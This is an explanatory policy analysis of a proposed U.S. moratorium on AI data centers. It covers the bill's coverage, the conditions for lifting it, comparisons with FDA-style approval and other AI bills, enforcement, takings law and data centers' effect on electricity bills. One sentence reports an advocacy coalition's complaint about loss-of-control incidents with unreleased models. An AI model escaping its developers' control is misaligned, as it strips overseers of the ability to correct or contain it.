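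Physical limits would narrow the gap between the two readings. NVIDIA designed Vera Rubin NVL72 to fit the same rack footprint as the GB300, but it can need over 60 percent more power. A hall with enough electricity for 100 GB300 racks at 140 kW each could run only about 61 Vera Rubin racks at 227 kW each. To fill the other spaces, the owner would have to add power and cooling, which would count as an upgrade on almost any reading.

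At a half-finished campus, the completed buildings could keep running, but work on the rest would stop. The ban would cover an unfinished hall whether it counts as part of a new data center or as an addition to an existing one.

Two of the country's largest campuses were partly finished in November 2026. Epoch AI estimated that Amazon had installed 1,037 MW of a planned 1,925 MW of computing hardware at New Carlisle, Indiana, the home of Project Rainier, and that SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee had 946 MW of a planned 1,531 MW. Had the bill taken effect that month, it would have halted nearly 1,500 MW of planned computing capacity at the two sites until the moratorium ended. Cleanview's figures are higher because they count all the power a campus can draw, but the finished share at each site is nearly the same.

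Some disputes over work at such a campus would probably end up in court. Installing racks in a finished shell looks like construction, since the bill's definition of a data center includes racks, but switching on racks already installed might not be. A gas plant on the campus would probably fall under the ban if the data center's owner also owned the plant. If an unrelated power company owned it, the plant might be exempt, and its construction could continue while all other work on the site stopped. Troutman Pepper Locke advises developers to specify in their contracts who would pay for idle labor, equipment storage and extended insurance during a moratorium.

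### How much planned capacity the bill would cover

The 20 MW limit exempts very little of what companies plan to build. According to Construction Dive, a 100 MW project would have been among the largest on the market a couple of years ago, but the benchmark is now projects above 1,000 MW. In June 2026, Cleanview (2026) listed 1,106 planned American projects with a combined capacity of 331,732 MW, an average of 300 MW each.

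Those totals don't give the size of each project, but at least 93 percent of planned capacity must be in projects above the 20 MW limit. With 1,106 projects in all, those of 20 MW or less can add up to no more than 22,120 MW, which is less than 7 percent of the total.

To meet the test, a large project must also have dense racks or liquid cooling. No public database records which projects will have them, but most probably will. In the Uptime Institute survey, about 70 percent of operators planned to build or upgrade space for high-density equipment within a year. That figure covers sites of all sizes around the world, and the share is likely to be higher among giant new campuses in the United States. One rack wired for 20 kW would satisfy the equipment requirement, and developers would have little reason to put up a building that could never house AI. The use test would add some smaller sites.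 The bill would probably cover around nine-tenths of planned capacity, though this estimate is uncertain, mainly because less is known about the projects' equipment than about their size.

That is a share of planned projects, some of which companies will never build. In November, Cleanview counted 274 campuses under construction and 703 more not yet started. Crews at most of the 274 would have to stop work on the day the bill became law. Of the other 703, the moratorium would block some that were about to start and some that would have failed anyway.

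## What Congress would have to pass before building could resume

Work at those sites could resume only after Congress had passed one or more laws that "ensure" a list of results, and one of those laws had expressly ended the moratorium. Section 3(b)(1) groups the results into three conditions, all of which Congress would have to meet: (A) on approving AI products, (B) on workers and wealth, and (C) on data centers built afterward. A federal rule on electricity prices would cover only one part of condition (C), although the Washington Examiner reported that such a rule would lift the moratorium.

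The bill does not name anyone to judge whether a law "ensures" these things, so in practice Congress would judge its own work when it voted to end the moratorium. That vote could come before any new rules took effect, because the conditions require laws, not working agencies. The sponsors' *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* says the new legislation "must include, but is not limited to" the listed items. The bill itself has no such phrase, so laws that covered only the list would be enough.

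### Condition (A): approval before release

Congress would have to pass a law requiring the federal government to "review and approve" AI products before their release. The review would have to establish that each product is "safe and effective" and poses no danger to privacy, civil rights, working families' health and well-being, or "the future of humanity". The law would have to ban the release of unapproved products and give an agency the power to refuse approval. The bill does not define "artificial intelligence products" or set a minimum size, so the condition, read literally, covers spam filters as well as the newest chatbots.

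"Safe and effective" is a phrase from drug law. Since 1938 American drug makers have had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug is safe before they sell it, and since 1962 also that it works. A company starts with laboratory and animal tests. It then typically gives the drug to 20 to 100 people to find a tolerable dose, and to up to several hundred patients to look for benefits and side effects. The final trials usually involve 300 to 3,000 patients, often with a comparison group on a placebo or an existing treatment, and take one to four years. The FDA's review usually takes another six to ten months. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never win approval.

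The FDA weighs a drug's benefits against its risks for a particular use, so it can approve a drug that does some harm. The company may then advertise the drug only for that use. But people ask the same general-purpose model to write code, draft contracts and comfort them, so a trial would have no single result to measure.

Regulators could approve a model for stated uses, such as tutoring or medical advice, and require evidence for each. The FDA already does this for medical devices that use AI and has authorized more than 1,000 of them, mostly for reading scans. It can also approve specified kinds of updates in advance, which would help with models that companies revise often. But chatbots have no equivalent of the doctor who decides who gets a prescription drug, so anyone can put one to a use that nobody has tested.

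The alternative is to let customers judge effectiveness and to test powerful models only for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. AI companies and government testers already do some of this testing. It would meet only part of condition (A), because it reveals little about privacy or civil rights. No trial could settle whether a model threatens humanity's future, because drug trials work by counting how often something happens in a sample of patients, and a catastrophe that can happen only once can't be counted beforehand.

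Review on the FDA's timetable would also delay models for a long time by the industry's standards. In February, Sanders cited a pace at which the length of tasks AI can finish doubles about every seven months. At that pace, a model that spent ten months in review would come out when the best unreleased models could handle tasks about 2.7 times as long. People who want a slowdown might welcome that delay, but condition (A) applies only to release, so a law could satisfy it and still let the developer use the model in-house throughout the review. In September, a coalition of advocacy groups complained to Senate leaders about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026).

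None of the main AI bills before Congress would set up this kind of approval. The House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) comes closest to the FDA's way of weighing risk. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it in July with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The biggest developers would have to hire verifiers licensed by the Commerce Department, who would report on the developers' safety practices at least every six months. The verifiers would ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

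Under the FRONTIER Act, however, developers would not need permission to release a model. The commerce secretary could suspend one that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", which must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The government would have to justify stopping a model, whereas drug law requires a company to show that a drug is safe and effective before selling it. A model that discriminated against job applicants would not meet the threshold for suspension. Unlike condition (A), the act would cover models that developers use only in-house.

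A proposal by Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to their most advanced models at least 21 days before release. The law firm King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) describes this as a mandatory checkpoint without a licensing system. The NSA could offer guidance but could not block a release, even if testing was unfinished. Trump's Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, only invites companies to submit models.

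Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar discussed going further. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that their draft would let the government block certain models, subject to challenge in court, but that the negotiators had published no text by mid-September. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by the end of that month.

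In October Anthropic circulated its own draft bill. It has the same thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a model, and the court would not have to defer to the department's judgment. Hashim argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026) that this could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today.

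| Proposal | What happens before release | Who could stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| Condition (A) | The government reviews every AI product | The government, by withholding approval |
| Executive Order 14409 | Companies may offer models for testing up to 30 days ahead | Nobody, under this order |
| Warner's bill, S. 5061 | Companies must give the NSA access at least 21 days ahead | Nobody; the NSA gives guidance |
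| FRONTIER Act | Large developers must assess a model's risks and have a disclosure statement on file, but need no approval | The commerce secretary, for an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar's draft | Senators were still negotiating over testing | The government, subject to challenge in court |
| Anthropic's draft | Outside evaluators, who need no license, assess developers | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request |

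The groups behind the September letter asked for at least binding government safety standards with mandatory independent audits, but even they did not ask for approval before release. In October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the committee that holds S. 4214, released a plan that gives the federal government a role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

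### Condition (B): jobs and wealth

Congress would also have to ensure that workers benefit from AI and robotics, "not just the wealthy owners of Big Tech companies". The bill requires this to include both policies to prevent job displacement due to AI and a share of the companies' wealth for the American people.

To meet the jobs condition, Congress would only have to put policies "in place to prevent" displacement, whether or not they succeed. Sanders has proposed a tax on companies that replace workers with machines, which would probably qualify, and a 32-hour week at full pay, which might. A retraining program is less likely to qualify because it mostly helps people who have already lost their jobs.

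The bill requires that the companies' wealth be shared but doesn't specify an amount. Read literally, a dividend of $10 a year for each American would be enough. The companies could also argue that they already share their wealth by paying taxes. A more serious plan might copy Alaska, which has put part of its oil revenue into a public fund since the 1970s and pays residents a yearly dividend.

Bills now before Congress would do much less. Sen. Mark Warner's office says one aim of his July package is to prepare workers for economic disruption, an aim that assumes disruption will happen. In November 2025 Warner and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced a bill to make large companies report layoffs caused by AI. The reports would help Congress measure displacement but would not prevent it. Khanna's proposal to tax AI that displaces labor and spend the money on public jobs is closer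 to what the sponsors want.

Economists still disagree about how many jobs AI has displaced. Without an agreed figure to measure a law against, the decision that it had done enough would be political.

### Condition (C): the data centers that come afterward

Congress could not check in advance whether these later data centers would comply with condition (C), so it would have to write the rules and choose someone to apply them at each site.

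No AI data center could increase consumers' electricity or other utility bills. On this requirement, the sponsors are closest to the White House, which asked Congress in March to ensure that residential customers do not pay more because of data centers. Several narrower bills would make data center owners pay for the power they need, but the sponsors' wording allows no increase in consumers' bills. Because bills often rise for several reasons at once, state commissions, which set most retail rates, would have to work out how much of an increase came from a single data center.

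The environmental requirement is even stricter. A data center must not "exacerbate the threat of climate change or harm the environment", but one that runs entirely on solar power still takes land, steel and concrete. No law could ensure zero harm, so Congress would have to choose a standard, such as enough new clean power to match all the electricity a site uses, and treat any data center that met it as harmless.

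Warner's data center bill, S. 5054, is much milder. According to King & Spalding, it would require sites of 25 MW or more to disclose their water and electricity use, whether or not they run AI. AI data centers would generally lose a tax break that lets businesses deduct much of the cost of new equipment at once, unless they had a high-level green-building certificate.

The bill does not define "subsidy", so it is unclear whether that tax break, which is open to many kinds of business, would count as a subsidy forbidden by condition (C). The bill's reporting rules mention federal, state and local subsidies, so the sales-tax exemptions that many states offer data centers would probably count. The Supreme Court has held that Congress cannot tell state legislatures what laws to pass, but Congress could probably forbid the companies to accept the subsidies.

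Communities must also be able to approve or reject a project. Many already can, through zoning, and the White House framework would leave that power in place. Congress would have to decide which communities a data center "would affect", which is difficult because the host town may collect the property tax while the next town gets the noise, and customers of the same utility may live a hundred miles away. Congress would also have to decide whether communities give their approval through a town council or a public vote.

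Finally, the data centers must create union jobs, with prevailing wages (the usual local rate for each trade), apprenticeships and project labor agreements. Congress has required prevailing wages on federal construction since 1931, and in 2022 it made clean-energy tax credits five times as large for projects that paid them and used apprentices. Both laws attach these requirements to federal money, but condition (C) bans subsidies, so Congress would have to impose them directly on private construction. It could not guarantee union jobs for the technicians who run a finished site, because those workers decide whether to unionize.

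### The clause that ends the moratorium, and a way around it

If Congress passed laws that met every condition but did not mention the moratorium, building would still be illegal. Section 3(b)(2) requires one of those laws to include a provision that "expressly terminates the moratorium". If Congress acted in stages, it could put the provision in the last law.

This second requirement would stop developers from arguing in court that a new AI law had met the conditions and ended the moratorium. It would also give members of Congress who wanted the moratorium for its own sake another chance to keep it, by voting for the safety and labor rules but opposing the sentence that let construction resume.

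Congress could also end the moratorium after meeting only some of the sponsors' conditions, or none of them. The Supreme Court said in *Dorsey v. United States* (2012) that a later Congress is free to repeal an earlier statute, change it or make exceptions to it. A single sentence in a spending bill could repeal the moratorium, or exempt military sites or every project already under way.

The bill requires Congress to end the moratorium "expressly," but the Court also said in the same case that a later Congress need not use any particular words if its meaning is clear. Judges are still reluctant to find that Congress repealed a law without saying so, and the requirement would make them more reluctant. A law that only sped up data center permits would probably leave the moratorium in force.

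The moratorium's main protection would be the difficulty of passing any law. As long as the Senate keeps its 60-vote rule for ending debate, 41 senators could block a repeal.

### Leverage or an indefinite halt

Sen. Bernie Sanders's office calls the moratorium a "reasonable pause", and Sanders said it "will give us time", as quoted in Engadget's *Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez introduce a bill to pause US data center construction*. The Washington Examiner called it a moratorium of "unspecified length". Both descriptions fit the bill's text. How long the halt would last depends on whether the sponsors and their allies would trade away some of the conditions.

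If the sponsors are using the conditions as bargaining leverage, they could accept something like the FRONTIER Act, plus a rule on who pays for power, and vote to end the halt. The halt has no realistic prospect of ending if they insist on the full list, because no law can ensure that a data center does no environmental harm, and the main bills in Congress are far from meeting conditions (A) and (B).

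California has had a conditional moratorium on new nuclear plants for half a century. In June 1976 Governor Jerry Brown signed laws that barred new plants until the state's energy commission found that the federal government had approved a demonstrated technology for disposing of high-level waste. Days later voters rejected a stricter ballot measure by about two to one. In 1978 the commission found that no such technology existed. San Diego Gas & Electric tried to get an exemption from the legislature for its planned Sundesert plant, failed, and dropped the project. The United States still has no permanent repository for spent nuclear fuel, and no company has built a plant in California under the 1976 laws.

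California's condition was far more precise than anything in the Sanders bill, because it depended on one factual question and named the body that would answer it. But California needed the federal government to act before the condition could be met, whereas Congress could meet the bill's conditions itself.

Utilities and data center companies also have different incentives. California exempted reactors already under construction, and orders for new ones stopped across the country by the end of the 1970s, so utilities had little reason to keep fighting the state's moratorium. The Sanders bill exempts nobody, so companies with half-built campuses would lobby for a way out from the first day.

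Other states repealed their bans before the conditions were met. Wisconsin passed a similar law in 1983 and repealed it by an ordinary legislative vote in 2016, when there was still no national repository for nuclear waste.

A federal pause on some virus research is a better precedent for the sponsors. In October 2014 the White House halted new funding for experiments that could make influenza, SARS and MERS viruses more dangerous, until the government had a policy for reviewing them. The Department of Health and Human Services issued the policy in December 2017, and funding resumed. The pause lasted more than three years, even though the executive branch could set the policy and lift the pause without a vote in Congress.

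The leverage reading is more plausible, because Congress could end the halt on any terms it agreed on. A deal that met some of the conditions is more likely than laws that met them all. But the precedents suggest that even a deal could take years, and the bill has no expiry date that would end the halt if negotiations failed.

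## How the pause would be enforced and challenged in court

The pause would last until Congress reached a deal, but section 3(b), which forbids construction, does not name anyone to enforce the ban. Section 3(c) comes closest to an enforcement plan, requiring the Secretary of Energy to publish reports and giving the Secretary some powers to investigate. The Secretary of Commerce would handle the separate ban on exports.

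### What the Energy Department would publish

Every three months, the Secretary would have to report to Congress on each AI data center in the country, including those already running, and post the report online. The U.S. Congress text of the Senate bill requires eleven kinds of information about every site:

| Subject | What the report would have to include |
|---|---|
| Money and agreements | "Financial vehicles" involved in running the site; agreements on land, on utilities and with governments; a certification that the site has used no subsidies |
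| Resources | Water use; energy use and infrastructure needs |
| Pollution | Greenhouse gases on and off the site, with fenceline air monitoring; wastewater and heat; cooling chemicals; noise |
| Work | Wages and benefits; temporary and permanent jobs |

Fenceline monitoring measures air pollution at the edge of a property to show what reaches the neighbors. The sponsors do not define "financial vehicles", but the phrase probably covers the loans, bonds and special-purpose companies that developers use to pay for a campus.

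The public has little of this information today. Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt (2026) note in *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid*, a report for Congress, that nobody has comprehensive figures even for how much electricity data centers use. The federal Energy Information Administration once piloted a survey of 50 data centers and got nine responses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption*. The reports could therefore be useful even to people who oppose the moratorium.

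The department's quarterly reports would take a lot of work. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Center Energy Infrastructure* (2025) cites an industry count of more than 4,200 data centers operating in the United States. If only a tenth of them met the bill's definition, the department would have to describe about 420 sites four times a year. The bill provides no money for this and sets no date for the first report.

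The bill requires the Secretary, not the companies, to report, so an owner would not have to file anything until the department asked. Some of the information may not exist. For example, the Secretary must publish fenceline monitoring results, but the bill does not require anyone to install the monitors.

Companies often treat their power contracts and land deals as confidential, and the bill makes no exception for trade secrets. Another data center reporting bill, printed in the Congressional Record, would keep information that officials consider proprietary out of the published report. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that the government can owe compensation if it publishes trade secrets it had promised to protect. Because the sponsors promise no secrecy, companies would have a weaker claim to compensation.

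### The "no subsidy" certification

Owners of many sites could not truthfully provide the certification. Troutman Pepper Locke counts 38 states that offer tax incentives for data centers, although 28 of them were considering bills to end or reduce those benefits in May 2026. Virginia's sales tax exemption for computer equipment, due to run until 2035, covers companies that invest and hire enough. Owners may also have claimed the federal credits and deductions for clean or efficient energy that the Congressional Research Service's *Energy Tax Benefits for Data Centers* (2025) describes.

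The certification would state that a data center "has not utilized any" federal, state or local subsidies. Read alone, those words have no time limit, so one tax break ten years ago would permanently disqualify a site. But each report covers a particular period, and the Secretary could reasonably ask only about the last three months. Even under that reading, a Virginia operator that bought servers tax-free during the quarter could not make the certification.

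The bill does not specify what would happen next. It would not make past subsidies illegal, because condition (C) bans subsidies only for data centers built or upgraded after the moratorium. The Secretary might publish the report without the certification, and readers could infer that the site had received public money, but not how much. A requirement to list each subsidy and its value would be easier to comply with and would give the public more information. Owners would have a strong reason not to lie, since knowingly making a false statement to a federal agency is already a crime.

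### Powers to investigate

The Secretary "may" check information about the reports and the moratorium by issuing subpoenas, sending written questions, inspecting sites, and making future permits depend on compliance.

The first three would let the department find out whether a company was still building. If an owner ignored a subpoena, the government would normally ask a federal judge to enforce it. If an owner turned inspectors away, the inspectors might need a warrant, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) that workplace safety inspectors generally needed one. But satellite images would show much of the construction without a visit.

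The fourth power is weaker than it sounds because the Energy Department issues few of the permits that a data center needs. Most come from local governments and state agencies. In some states, an energy commission controls where large customers can connect to the grid, as The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers* (2026) explains. No federal permit applies to every project. When a project does need federal approval, it usually comes from another agency, such as the Army Corps of Engineers for work in wetlands or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for a reactor.

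The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) is part of the Energy Department but makes its own decisions. Lawson and colleagues explain that the Energy Secretary can propose rules to FERC and issue emergency orders to keep the grid running. In May 2026, the department used an emergency order to let PJM, the grid operator for much of the Mid-Atlantic and Midwest, call on data centers' backup generators as a last resort. Neither power would let the Secretary stop the construction of a data center.

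The department controls its own land, which Trump has told it to offer to data center developers, and it could refuse to lease that land to a company that broke the moratorium. It could not order a county to refuse a permit, because the rule against commanding state legislatures also protects state and local officials. Congress can still regulate companies directly and override conflicting state laws, as the law and policy site Just Security explains. State and local officials could choose to help enforce the ban, but the federal government would have to enforce it without their help in places that wanted the construction.

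A threat to withhold permits would also have little force during the moratorium, when a permit to build an AI data center would be useless. The threat would matter more to a company that expected to build again afterward.

### Stopping work without a penalty clause

The bill contains no fines or criminal penalties. It does not give any agency the power to issue a stop-work order or give neighbors, unions or competitors a right to sue. The sponsors' *Section by Section* (2026) summary mentions none of these either.

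The ban would still be law, and the Justice Department could ask a federal court for an injunction ordering a company to stop building. A company that disobeyed would be in contempt of court, and the judge could fine it heavily or jail the people responsible. Because the penalties would come from violating the court order, a company that stopped as soon as a judge told it to might face no penalty for the work it had already done.

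Federal courts have allowed the government to enforce statutes with remedies that Congress did not list. In *Wyandotte Transportation v. United States* (1967), for example, the Supreme Court let the government sue those responsible for a sunken chlorine barge for the cost of removing it. The Court has since become warier of expanding judges' powers, and in *Trump v. CASA* (2025) it limited injunctions that protect people who are not part of a lawsuit. A builder could argue that Congress left out injunctions on purpose, but that argument would probably fail because the ban would have almost no effect without them.

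An injunction has to describe what a company must stop doing, so judges in the first cases would have to decide what "upgrading" and "at scale" mean.

The larger weakness is that enforcement would depend on the president. Trump has ordered agencies to speed up data center construction, and his Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, asked FERC in October 2025 to help large data centers connect to the grid. If the Justice Department declined to sue over a project, its opponents could do little to stop it. Courts usually refuse to review an agency's decision not to enforce a law (*Heckler v. Chaney*, 1985), and they let private people sue under a federal statute only if Congress meant to allow it (*Alexander v. Sandoval*, 2001). Neighbors might be able to challenge a banned project's federal permit, but many projects would not need one.

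Most large companies would probably stop building anyway. Banks seldom want to finance illegal construction, and loan agreements usually require borrowers to obey the law. Commenting on the bill, Troutman Pepper Locke warns that lenders may change their terms because of the risk of a halt. Amazon or Meta would also have to explain to shareholders why it was spending billions of dollars on a building that a court could close. A smaller developer with private money and a nearly finished site would have more reason to risk continuing.

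### Whether Congress can halt construction

Published commentary on this bill deals mostly with business risk, so how the Constitution would apply to it has to be inferred largely from general law and writing about other moratoriums.

Congress would rely on its power to regulate commerce among the states. In September 2026 the Congressional Research Service concluded that Congress could use this power to regulate how companies design, locate, build and run data centers, according to a summary by Legis1. Lower courts have widely treated the internet as a channel of interstate commerce. Data centers are part of the internet, but no court has yet ruled on them specifically. *Some lawmakers want to rein in data centers. It’s not that simple* (Davidson, 2026) also calls the extent of federal authority untested.

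The moratorium would very likely survive a challenge arguing that construction is a local matter and that land use has always belonged to the states. Opponents could cite *United States v. Lopez* (1995), in which the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on guns near schools because carrying a gun there was not an economic activity. But building an AI data center plainly is an economic activity, and the owner buys chips and equipment from other states and usually serves customers across the country. The Court has also let Congress regulate local activities that together affect a national market, including growing marijuana at home in *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005).

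Davidson's experts mainly expect disputes between FERC and the states over who regulates electricity. Those could arise later, if Congress writes the law on consumers' bills that condition (C) requires.

### Compensation for halted projects

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. A regulation can count as a taking even if the owner keeps the land. If the regulation leaves the land with no economic use, the government must normally pay, under *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992). For anything less, courts use the test from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978), which weighs how much the owner lost, how far the regulation upset the expectations behind the investment, and what kind of action the government took. Owners usually lose under this test.

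The leading case on moratoriums is *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002). In the early 1980s the agency stopped nearly all building on sensitive land around Lake Tahoe while it wrote a plan to keep runoff from clouding the water. Several hundred landowners sued, and the case lasted 18 years, according to California Planning & Development Report. They argued that their land had no economic use during the halt and that the agency therefore automatically owed them compensation.

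The Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three. Justice John Paul Stevens reasoned that the land would regain its value when the ban ended, so judges had to consider the owners' property rights as a whole, not just the 32 months of the moratorium. A temporary halt could still be a taking, but courts would have to decide case by case under *Penn Central*. *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae Supporting Respondents* (Olson, Cruden and colleagues) had sided with the planning agency on behalf of the federal government.

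The Supreme Court set no maximum length for a moratorium, and Dumas, in *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council, Inc. v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency*, praised that choice as wise. However, Justice Stevens wrote that a halt of more than one year might deserve "special skepticism". Chief Justice Rehnquist (2002), in *Supreme Court Dissenting Opinion III*, accepted that ordinary planning delays need no compensation, but he counted the Tahoe halt as nearly six years long and thought the landowners should be paid.

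The Sanders bill has no end date, so Stevens's reasoning fits it less well. Nobody could tell a landowner when the property would regain its value, and a buyer might price the land as if the ban were permanent. Even the federal pause on virus research lasted about 38 months, longer than the Tahoe moratorium. The sponsors could easily add an end date. The AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* cites their bill as a strong example but recommends a "time-bound" moratorium.

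Unlike the Tahoe ban, the bill blocks only one use of the land. An owner could still build a warehouse, or even an ordinary data center without dense racks or liquid cooling. Most owners of empty land would therefore fail the *Lucas* test even if the moratorium never ended, and they would also have a weak case under *Penn Central*.

A developer with a half-built data center would have a better claim. The developer may have had every permit and spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a shell that may be worth little for any other purpose. But courts generally compare the loss with the value of the whole property, which would weaken the claims of companies with the biggest campuses. Amazon's finished halls at New Carlisle, for example, could keep earning money. A company whose only building was unfinished could show a much larger loss relative to what it owned.

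Columbia Law School's *Local Moratoria Against Data Center Construction* advises towns that want to avoid compensating property owners to keep a moratorium short, apply it only to future projects, exempt applications already filed, and make exceptions for hardship. The same constitutional test would apply to Congress, and the sponsors have taken none of these precautions. Owners could also argue that the moratorium is partly leverage to get laws passed on jobs and AI products, which have little to do with a half-built data center. The Tahoe agency, by contrast, halted building while it studied how building affected the lake.

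A successful takings claim would probably not restart construction, because the normal remedy is money. Owners would generally have to seek it in the Court of Federal Claims, one project at a time. The government would still owe compensation after a repeal, because under *First English v. Los Angeles County* (1987) it must pay for the period when a regulation amounted to a taking. Individual projects cost billions of dollars, so the total could be large even if only a few owners won.

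### Contracts already signed

*Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*, a client alert from the law firm WilmerHale, lists interference with contracts among the possible grounds for challenging data center restrictions. That ground is weak against this bill because the Constitution's ban on impairing contracts applies only to the states. Congress can disrupt private contracts if it has a rational reason to.

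Developers in several states also claim "vested rights", meaning that a builder who has a valid permit and has spent money relying on it may finish building. A federal statute would override this state-law protection, but the permit and the spending would still help a developer seeking compensation under *Penn Central*.

Builders, suppliers and landlords would mostly have to divide the losses among themselves. Many construction contracts excuse a party when a new law makes the work illegal, but those contracts differ on who pays for the delay. A developer that had promised a utility minimum payments for new power lines might still owe them without a data center to use the power.

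A company that had leased federal land for a data center could claim that the pause broke its contract and seek its money back, unless its lease put the risk of new laws on the company. In the 1980s oil companies paid the government $156 million for leases off North Carolina, and in 1990 Congress blocked approval of their drilling plans until officials had completed further environmental reviews. The Supreme Court ruled in *Mobil Oil v. United States* (2000) that the government had broken its contracts and had to return the money.

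## Electricity bills, water and climate

New data centers have raised other people's electricity bills in PJM, the power market that serves 67 million people from New Jersey to Illinois. The evidence for such increases elsewhere is weaker. Until 2024, most evidence suggested the opposite, with inflation-adjusted prices falling in the states where electricity use grew fastest. The environmental harms are small as a share of national totals but can be serious for people who live near a site.

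Food & Water Watch's *Sanders/AOC AI Data Center Act is Desperately Needed as Energy Bills Skyrocket* (2026) makes the broader case for the bill, blaming data centers for "skyrocketing" rates, drained water supplies, lost farmland and climate change. It gives no figures for any of these. In October 2025, the group became the first national organization to call for a halt.

### How a large new user changes everyone else's bill

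An electricity bill pays for generating power and for the network that delivers it. A data center can raise both costs. When a utility builds a line, a substation or a power plant to serve a data center, state regulators usually let the utility recover the cost, plus a profit, from its customers over several decades. If rates spread that cost over all customers, households pay part of it. They pay more if the data center closes early or never opens.

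A data center can also lower bills, because much of a utility's cost is fixed and can be spread over more sales. Suppose a utility spends $500 million a year on its network and sells 10 million megawatt-hours (MWh), which comes to $50 per MWh. (An average home uses a little less than one MWh a month.) A 120 MW data center running constantly would buy about 1.05 million MWh a year. If the utility needed no new equipment to serve it, the network cost would fall to about $45 per MWh for everyone. If the data center added $80 million a year to the utility's costs, the network cost would rise to about $52 per MWh. It would stay at $50 if the data center added about $53 million a year.

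The extra cost depends heavily on when the data center uses power, because utilities build for the few busiest hours of the year. A site that can cut its use in those hours needs much less new equipment. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a report for New Jersey's utility regulator, cites an estimate that PJM's total costs would be $15 billion to $16 billion a year lower if new data centers could connect on the condition that they cut their use in those hours.

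### The capacity auctions in PJM

Much of the best evidence that data centers raise bills comes from PJM's capacity auctions. In these auctions, PJM pays power plant owners to promise that their plants will be available in a future year. PJM forecasts the highest demand of that year, adds a reserve, and accepts offers starting with the cheapest. Every plant in an area receives the same price, including plants that opened decades ago. When supply is short, a small increase in demand can therefore raise the payment to all of them.

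According to Lahvis and colleagues, PJM forecasts that its summer peak demand will grow from about 156,000 MW in 2026 to 183,000 MW in 2030 and 222,000 MW in 2036. PJM attributed about 30,000 of the 32,000 MW of growth between 2024 and 2030 to data centers.

Monitoring Analytics, the independent firm that monitors PJM's markets, recalculated the auctions without data center growth. Its results for the first three auctions after prices jumped appear in the New Jersey report, and its president, Joseph Bowring, gave the latest figure to Utility Dive:

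| Year of supply, from June | Price per MW per day | Data centers' share of the cost | Extra capacity bought because of data centers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | $28.92 | No estimate | No estimate |
| 2025–26 | $269.92 | 64% | 1.7% |
| 2026–27 | $329.17 | 45% | 0.7% |
| 2027–28 | $333.44 | 40% | 1.0% |
| 2028–29 | $325.00 | 38% | No estimate |

Bowring attributed $29.4 billion of the $63.6 billion cost of the last four auctions to data centers. The falling percentages understate data centers' effect because PJM capped the price in the last three auctions, under an agreement with the governors of its 13 states and federal regulators. Without the cap, data centers would have accounted for about 74 percent of the cost in both 2026–27 and 2027–28.

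Data centers caused only part of the first jump. The monitor's figures imply that the 2025–26 price would have been around $100 without them, still more than three times the previous year's price. PJM had also changed how it credits power plants, which reduced the capacity they could sell.

High prices are meant to attract new plants but so far have attracted few. Power Magazine reports that only about 525 MW of new or upgraded capacity won a place in the latest auction. A data center can open in two or three years, while a new gas plant often takes five or more. PJM also guarantees its price for only one year, which gives little assurance to investors in a plant that will run for decades. Most of the extra money has gone to the owners of existing plants, and the last two auctions still left PJM short of its reserve target.

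### From the auction to a household bill

If a house draws 3 kW in the grid's busiest hours, when the air conditioning is on, its electricity supplier has to buy at least 0.003 MW of capacity for it. At the latest price of $325 per MW per day, that capacity costs about 98 cents a day, or $29.66 a month, compared with $2.64 a month at the 2024–25 price. If data centers account for 38 percent of the latest auction's cost, they add about $11 to this household's monthly bill.

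Another of the monitor's figures is similar. Utility Dive (2026) reports that data centers added $10.48 per MWh, or about 9 percent, to PJM's wholesale price of power through July. That is about $9 a month for an average home. This covers only capacity. According to Bowring, data centers have also raised the price of the electricity itself and the cost of transmission.

Not every household in PJM pays this much. PJM (2026) notes that customers whose utilities own power plants or have long-term contracts with them do not pay the auction price for that supply. New Jersey has no such protection. Average bills there rose by roughly 17 to 20 percent in 2025, although data centers account for only part of the increase.

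### The rest of the country

Outside PJM, the best evidence comes from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a federal research center, and the consultancy Brattle. They compared changes in electricity use and price in each state from 2019 to 2024. According to the American Public Power Association's summary, inflation-adjusted prices fell in the states where use grew fastest and generally rose where use shrank. The pattern held in a regression, a statistical method that allows for other influences on price. The presence of many data centers did not appear to change the result, according to the laboratory's slides, *Retail Electricity Prices* (2026).

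During those years, poles, wires and transmission lines accounted for most of the rise in costs, while extra power was fairly cheap. Higher sales spread the cost of the wires over more customers. Cheap power may also have attracted industry to some states, in which case low costs were a cause of the growth as well as a result of it.

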